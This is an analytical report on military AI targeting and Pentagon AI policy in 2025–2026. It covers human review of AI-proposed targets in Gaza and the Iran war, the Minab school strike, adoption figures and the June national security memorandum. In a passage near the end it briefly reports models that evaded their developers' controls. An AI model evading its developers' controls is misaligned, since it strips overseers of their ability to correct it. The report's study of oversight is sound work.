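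For a fairer test, researchers could list every weapon that a government advertised as safer in a given period, before looking at what happened next. They could then count how many entered service sooner or led to more attacks. Without such a count, the drone record shows that a safer-looking weapon can lead to more frequent use of force, but not how often that happens.

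## Human approval of AI-proposed targets in recent wars

In the second week of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to the trade site DefenseScoop. Human review is the safeguard that officials cite most often for military AI. The protection it adds is harder to measure than the failure rate of bomblets, which inspectors can check by counting the duds in a field. It depends on what the reviewers know, how much time they have and how often they reject a target.

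### From sensor data to strike

The US Army's targeting manual describes a cycle of deciding, detecting, delivering and assessing, and leaves final approval with the commander, according to Global Security Review. With a decision-support system such as Maven, a target goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and intelligence reports.
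2. A model marks a possible target, such as a missile launcher, usually with a confidence score.
3. The software ranks the proposals and adds coordinates.
4. An analyst checks what the object is and who is near it.
5. A lawyer advises on whether an attack would be lawful.
6. A commander approves or refuses the strike.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed in a Palantir video how Maven moves a detected target into a "workflow" for military leaders. He said the process had previously taken eight or nine separate systems, according to ABC17 News.

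How long reviewers have depends on the kind of target. Armed forces choose "deliberate" targets in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Central Command has a list of these, built up over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But they may have only minutes to review a launcher that drives out of a tunnel.

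Reviews by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander can remain in the procedure but amount to little more than a click. An analyst who sees only the image and score that the software supplies has nothing to check them against. The lawyer may assume that the analyst has settled what the object is, and the commander may assume that both have done their jobs. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think language models make this worse because they produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

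One experiment found some evidence of automation bias in a military setting. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment does not show how trained officers behave, but it suggests that a short introductory course could leave reviewers too trusting of AI.

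Stress adds to the problem. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Perry World House, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under pressure. Testing an AI model alone cannot predict such failures. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current model tests do not adequately assess how people work with AI under stress, or whether their skills fade as they rely on it.

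### What happens when proposals multiply

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day. Together they have 12,000 minutes a day. If they must review every proposal, they have less time for each one as the number of proposals rises. The table assumes that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and that reviewers catch fewer errors when they hurry. All the figures are invented.

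| Proposals per day | Minutes per target | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 500 | 20% | 400 |

When the number of proposed targets grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong targets approved grows fortyfold, even though the software is no less accurate and a person still approves every target. In the break-even formula, the harm per strike, h, rises with the number of strikes, N, because both depend on the same 20 people.

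The headquarters could avoid this by hiring more reviewers, but it would need 200 to give 1,000 targets two hours each. It could also set a minimum review time. At 30 minutes per target, the 20 reviewers could approve at most 400 a day, however many the software proposed. Human approval would then limit the number of strikes as well as the errors, but a commander who wanted to strike quickly would have good reason to resent the minimum.

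Software saves some time without making anyone less safe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Part of the earlier work presumably consisted of moving information between systems, and retyping coordinates makes nobody safer. If commanders give the freed hours to reviewers, each target could get more scrutiny than before, but it will get less if they use the hours to strike more targets.

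The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI only supports the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike, or controls it. The example shows how an army could let AI move from support towards control without changing its rules, by accepting more of the AI's proposals.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In a 2023 interview before the war in Gaza began, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. The military uses Gospel mainly to propose buildings and other structures as targets, and it uses Lavender to propose people.

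In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the investigation, officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The sources also said the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant.

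One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would have had no such link to an armed group, and confirming that they were men would not have corrected the mistake.

The 10 per cent figure reportedly came from a manual check of a few hundred names, about two weeks into the war. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists and stopped requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence for each name. If this account is right, the test result led the army to reduce human review. That would be the closest known case of risk compensation inside a targeting staff, and it would have happened without any public announcement.

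The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack met international law and the military's own directives. The military described what its rules required, but gave no average review time, refusal rate or error rate that could contradict the officers' account of what they did. However, the officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to check their account against the military's records.

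Later reporting supported parts of the investigation. In December 2024 the New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike, far more than earlier limits had usually allowed. It also reported that the military had used up much of its prepared target list and turned to a little-tested method of finding new targets with AI. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its strikes were lawful.

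In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent. The military disputed the figures, and the database would not include fighters whom the military had failed to identify. The percentage covers the whole war, so it doesn't show how many people died because of Lavender. As with American drones in Pakistan, the rules changed at about the same time as use of the technology grew, so their effects are hard to separate.

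### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Americans called their campaign Operation Epic Fury. Officials confirmed that they were using AI but said little about which systems they used or how. Cooper said that "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he did not name, sifted data so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He gave an assurance about human decisions but no figures on the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the proposals they rejected.

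Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data, there were 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) counts 13,500 strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

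Kane and Chaudhry also cite a pace of 5,000 targets in one day, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. None of these figures measures how long a person looked at a target. Many of the first day's targets may have come from lists that staff had reviewed for years. If so, 1,000 targets in a day would not mean that each got only a few minutes of review.

Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These are informed opinions, and the records that could test them are secret.

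### The school in Minab

The campaign's best-documented error occurred on its first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts reach at least 175. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the United States opened a formal investigation in March. Officials told reporters that the preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably to an intelligence error about the location. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base but had been walled off from it since 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

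The final results were still secret in July and in October. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report about delays.

Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cited New York Times reporting that American officials in March considered AI an unlikely cause. Semafor's sources also blamed people and thought the compound would have been a deliberate (preplanned) target, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude had apparently not been decisive. But in October the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting, though he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus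 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role remains unresolved while the inquiry is unpublished.

Human approval did not prevent the strike on the school under any of these accounts, whether AI proposed the target or the ordinary process of lists, lawyers and repeated checks produced it without AI. A reviewer who consults the same outdated record as everyone else will confirm the error, even with an hour to review the target.

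A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that armed forces should have people exercise judgement when they have full information and no time pressure, rather than in the seconds of a machine-speed fight. This would help with fast-moving targets, but it would not have saved the school in the Minab strike if planners had approved the site years earlier and nobody had looked again. Early judgement therefore also needs a fresh check shortly before the strike.

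### Software that catches human mistakes

American forces made terrible identification errors long before Claude. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A fair comparison sets AI-assisted targeting against this record rather than against flawless human judgement.

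Minab is one of the better arguments for more software. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, because the military's systems were not connected, it missed an analyst's note that the building was a school. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps would flag such conflicts for a person to examine. Such a check adds a reason to stop, and it can run on every target without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

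According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, software that proposes targets, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, and these figures compare it with analysts working without it. An analyst who checks its proposals carefully could outperform both, while one who defers to it could do worse than an unaided analyst.

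Detecting more objects can also expose more people to attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle and a human decided to attack it, but if the survivor is right, neither step established who was inside.

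### Adoption with and without the promise

Cooper's assurance came too late to explain why the military adopted Maven. American forces had used its algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia since December 2017, and by 2026 the Maven Smart System was in command headquarters around the world. Early political opposition did not stop the programme. Google left in 2018 after engineers protested against its part in AI targeting, but Palantir stepped in, according to *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's version of the article for the monitoring group Airwars.

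The promise of human approval mattered more directly for Claude, because Anthropic's usage policy, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, excluded fully autonomous weapons. A system that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside that exclusion, so Anthropic could supply a model for targeting without breaking its own rule. Human approval may also have reassured some of Anthropic's staff. But the Pentagon would probably have found another model for Maven if Anthropic had refused from the start. It turned to OpenAI and others to take over Anthropic's role, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

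In Gaza, wartime need explains the Israeli army's use of Lavender better than public assurances do. The army reportedly widened that use in secret within weeks of the October 2023 attack, when it wanted more targets than its analysts could find. It gave public assurances about independent review only in response to the press, months after the bombing. These may have helped it keep its allies' support, but there is no good evidence that they did.

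Strikes may also have increased for a simpler reason than weaker opposition. Finding and preparing targets used to take so much staff time that it limited the pace of a campaign, and software relaxes that limit whether or not anyone believes the claims about safeguards. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the systems serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. On this account, the promise of human approval contributes by making the faster pace look controlled, which could discourage legislators from limiting it. That is plausible, especially since surveys find more support for military AI when people stay in control, but nobody has tested it on legislators.

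### The missing strikes without AI

To learn whether AI raised or lowered civilian harm in Iran, researchers would need to compare strikes planned with AI to strikes planned without it, against the same kinds of target and under the same rules. If Maven supported almost every American strike, there are hardly any strikes without AI to compare. Earlier wars are a poor substitute because the weapons, the enemy and the rules were different.

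Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports figures that Shabibi took from Airwars on American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

The number of strikes grew by a factor of 2.4, and civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

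These numbers are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer in practice, but they do not show that it made them deadlier. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where strikes no longer required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. That change could have caused the whole increase. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so it is not known which of the 153 did.

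When critics asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Perry World House recommends recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation. GAO found that the Pentagon's oversight lags well behind its adoption of AI, so keeping such records would be a large step.

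A log could also record how long each reviewer spent and how often they rejected a proposed target. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the reviewers weren't really checking them. To find out which, a headquarters could add known false targets to the queue during an exercise and count how many its reviewers approved, first at 100 proposals a day and then at 1,000.

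## Before and after the Pentagon's change of policy in January 2026

The Pentagon changed how it argued for military AI seven weeks before the war with Iran began. Its 2022 Pathway had presented responsible development as a route to faster adoption. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, demanded speed outright and dismissed part of the older approach as "Utopian Idealism" (Department of War, 2026). If military AI needs safety claims to overcome opposition, adoption should have slowed once the department stopped making them.

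### What Hegseth ordered

Secretary Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) was to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers were to treat meeting this deadline as a primary criterion when choosing models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly gained authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, testing and certification, wording that suggests a test can itself count as a blocker.

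By 8 July, new contracts for AI services were to allow the department "any lawful use" of a model. Under this clause, a supplier's usage policy can no longer prohibit anything the law allows. For example, if no law requires a person to approve a weapon's shots, a supplier that has signed the clause cannot require it either.

Hegseth also named seven priority projects, including a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, software agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the chatbot platform GenAI.mil. Each project's first demonstration was due within six months.

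CDAO was to measure how fast the projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected their missions. Future funding would depend mainly on use and mission impact. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors or civilian harm. The department would therefore learn how quickly AI was spreading but little about h, the harm per use.

The department stopped advertising its ethics and no longer accepted suppliers' limits, but it kept its assurance of human control, which surveys suggest the public values. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy omits AI ethics but does not rescind the long-stated preference for human control. In June, a Pentagon official still assured the news site NOTUS that the military kept "a human" in the loop "for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up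 For Debate*).

The drive for speed was not new either. Defense One counted this strategy as the Pentagon's third in four years for accelerating AI, and found that it had much in common with the 2023 one.

### Adoption on both sides of the date

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a 21-fold increase, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

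But GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, a month before the strategy. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Hegseth told staff that day to make it part of their daily work "immediately". A new platform that 3 million people have been urged to use will grow quickly in its first months anyway, so we would need a count from early January to credit the strategy with the increase.

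The published counts also conflict. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at the December launch. Mazol's figure of 80,000 is from January 2025, so the growth to 1.5 million took either six months or seventeen. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described the 1.5 million as workers who use the platform, without saying they use it daily. That is more plausible, since Mazol estimated in September that only about half a million people used generative AI almost every day.

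Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total was already almost 1.7 million at the start of July, so on Mazol's count it hardly changed over the summer. Yet two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so the two officials were evidently counting different things.

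| Measure | Before 9 January 2026 | After | Are they comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | About 80,000 in January 2025 | 1.7 million by September 2026 | Partly; the tools differ, and the later figure includes anyone who has tried GenAI.mil |
| Near-daily users | – | About 500,000 in September 2026 | No, one figure shows no trend |
| Users of the Maven Smart System | – | More than 100,000 in September 2026 | No, for the same reason |
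| AI use cases | – | 378 by February 2026 | No; many of these probably predate the strategy |
| Contracts for leading models | Anthropic, $200 million, July 2025 | OpenAI, classified work, February 2026 | No; the terms and the work differ |
| Suppliers on GenAI.mil | Google, from December 2025 | OpenAI and Starshield AI added on 31 August 2026 | Yes, and they show a long wait |
| Time from a model's release to fielding | – | Target of 30 days | No; a target is not a result |
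| Seven priority projects | GenAI.mil already running | First demonstrations due by 9 July 2026 | No; progress reports go to senior officials |

The row on suppliers shows that the department moved more slowly than Hegseth wanted. In December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, and on 12 January Hegseth announced that Grok was coming to Pentagon networks. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), ChatGPT and Grok joined only on 31 August, nearly nine months after the platform launched.

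Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, writes that ChatGPT arrived "after months of security testing". Both products had to qualify for handling sensitive unclassified data. Some checks therefore seem to have kept delaying systems after January, even under a secretary determined to remove barriers. This is evidence that a safeguard can slow adoption, although these checks protect the department's data rather than people near a target.

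The wait does not prove that the department missed its 30-day target, because admitting a new supplier takes longer than installing an update from an existing one. But in June, five months after Hegseth's order, the White House ordered agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, so the gap evidently still existed.

### What follows from faster adoption

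If adoption sped up while the department was withdrawing promises of restraint, such promises are not necessary for fast adoption, though they might still help where opposition is strong. The growth of GenAI.mil shows that office work can adopt AI quickly without them. It is a poor test of whether they help against strong opposition, because staff use the platform for tasks such as drafting documents and filling in travel forms, which few people outside the department would campaign against.

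Weapons would be a better test of the policy change, but the best-known systems were in service before it. American forces had used Maven since 2017 and Claude since 2024, so the January 2026 strategy cannot be the reason either was used in the Iran war.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts, is a more recent sign of speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth proposed it and want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. However, the idea had some support in Congress, where a Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June.

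At least four other things could have increased adoption in 2026:

- *The war with Iran.* From 28 February, commanders needed targets quickly, and legislators may have been reluctant to obstruct them.
- *Better models.* Mazol said the 80,000 early users had relied on "homebrew, bespoke models". Many of the later users may have come simply because commercial chatbots were more useful.
- *New money.* Hegseth's strategy drew on extra funds from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025.
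- *Earlier trust.* The department had spent six years promising ethical AI. Staff, allies and suppliers may have continued to rely on those promises after Hegseth stopped repeating them.

The record defence budget for 2027 is not among these causes, because it covers a year that began only in October 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion but criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology.

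The last item on the list is hard to assess. GAO found that the department had completed little more than half of its Responsible AI work, so any such trust was based more on promises than on results. But promises alone can build a reputation, and if they did, the harm from abandoning them might not appear for years.

All four causes would have pushed adoption up, so they could hide a slowdown that the withdrawal caused. Suppose the war and better models would have doubled the number of users, but lost trust reduced that total by a quarter. The department would still report growth of 50 per cent and might conclude that its promises had never mattered. The figures therefore show that AI can spread quickly in the department without much talk of ethics, but they don't rule out that dropping such talk slowed its spread.

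Apart from any opposition, a shortage of computing power may also have slowed the department's adoption of AI. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in September that AI was going into everything and that this was frightening because "we don't have the capacity", meaning computing power. Safety claims cannot speed up adoption where that shortage is holding it back.

### Resistance among suppliers

The new policy's clearest drawback was a dispute with a supplier. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, warned of "tension" between the new contract terms and companies' usage policies. Anthropic then refused to give up its two exceptions, and the dispute ended plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

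Cause and effect are clearer here than in the user figures, because Anthropic was responding directly to the Pentagon's demand. Dropping a promise of restraint did create a barrier, but it stopped only one company's product and the programme continued. Google's model was already on the platform, and OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" while attaching its own safeguards.

OpenAI's choice fits the critics' argument better than Anthropic's does. The Pentagon had lost interest in advertising restraint, so OpenAI did so instead, and the deployment went ahead.

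### Resistance in Congress and among the public

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for military AI as part of the annual defence bill, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Most of the text came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

Under these rules, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets, which would make it easier to check whether human reviewers were doing their job. A new repository would collect failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

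The committee wanted to write the review process in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, into law. This would stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving the process, because the board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. Congress had already legislated on the directive. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notification of waivers under it.

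In the same bill, senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work in a year when the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If it becomes law and money for testing does not follow, it could produce another set of safeguards that are mostly not put into practice.

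Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease over the administration's changes to AI policy. That is good evidence that the change provoked a reaction, but the dispute with Anthropic and the school strike in Minab happened in the same months and may also have contributed. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". He is worried about removing a safeguard, whereas critics of safety claims worry that advertising one will make it easier to use force. Both could be right, since removing a safeguard can change what a government is able to do, and advertising one can change what its voters will accept.

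The reaction has not yet delayed any system. The House version of the bill, which its committee approved on 5 June, is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. Advocates were still asking for more. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in the proposed protections for civilians, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress called for "robust guardrails" in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

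Public opinion appears to favour limits. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. It also reports that 76 per cent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance of Americans.

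A single poll cannot show that opposition grew after January. Respondents answered a week into the Iran war and days after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so both subjects were in the news. The question about lethal force also describes what the Pentagon says it already does, so someone who believed the Pentagon could answer yes and still support all of its AI systems.

### The June orders

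The White House returned to the language of safety within five months. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. On 5 June, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It requires agencies to speed up adoption and eliminate "unnecessary barriers", but also to use only systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

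In the memorandum, Trump requires "rigorous" testing, promises precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians", and forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House again spoke of "responsible use". Hegseth had presented speed and caution as conflicting in January, but Trump's memorandum combined them, much as the 2022 Pathway had.

Some of these limits are weaker than they sound. For example, a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the laws that already forbid it. The memorandum also removes a safeguard that suppliers had held. Companies may no longer keep the ability to disable a system the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI, which advertises that it can update its own safety software, would need permission for any major change.

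Observers disagreed about the direction of the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, came to the opposite conclusion. Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others. The two readings compare the June memorandum with different earlier policies. It is more cautious than the January strategy, but it contains no list of prohibited uses like Biden's. It orders officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days, which could restore some of the lost restrictions.

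The memorandum also set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, suggested that the update could radically change American policy on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the directive's current version, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

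If the White House restored safety language because its absence had caused political trouble, that would support the critics' view that such language removes barriers. Klare gives some support for this, quoting an AI safety advocate who said in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". But Klare mainly attributes the change to models that evaded their developers' controls, the quarrel with Anthropic, and Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials. These fears about dangerous software and unreliable suppliers would give a government reason to test AI even if voters did not object to its use in war.

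Restored promises may also persuade fewer people than the originals did. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays on the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz thinks the memorandum continues Biden's policy more than it changes it. He approves of the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should write the main protections into law, which would make the commitment more credible.

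### Britain as a comparison

Britain did not make a similar change. Its Ministry of Defence still works under JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, and still requires "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes. It has nevertheless tried to speed up adoption by creating a taskforce to get AI to the front line, limiting digital programmes to three years, and starting to test suppliers' models in its AI Model Arena.

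Britain's three-year limit covers a whole programme, so it can't be compared directly with the Pentagon's 30-day target for delivering a new model. The plans also don't show how many British soldiers and officials use AI, or how long a model takes to reach them, so it is unknown whether Britain is moving as fast as the Pentagon. Britain's example does show that a ministry can pursue speed without renouncing its principles, which counts against Hegseth's view that the two conflict.

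Monthly user counts from Britain and the United States would allow a stronger test, because staff in both countries could use many of the same improving commercial models in 2026, but only the Pentagon changed its policy. If use grew at similar rates in both countries before January and at different rates afterwards, the gap would be some evidence of the policy's effect, after allowing for the Iran war and the American order to start using GenAI.mil.
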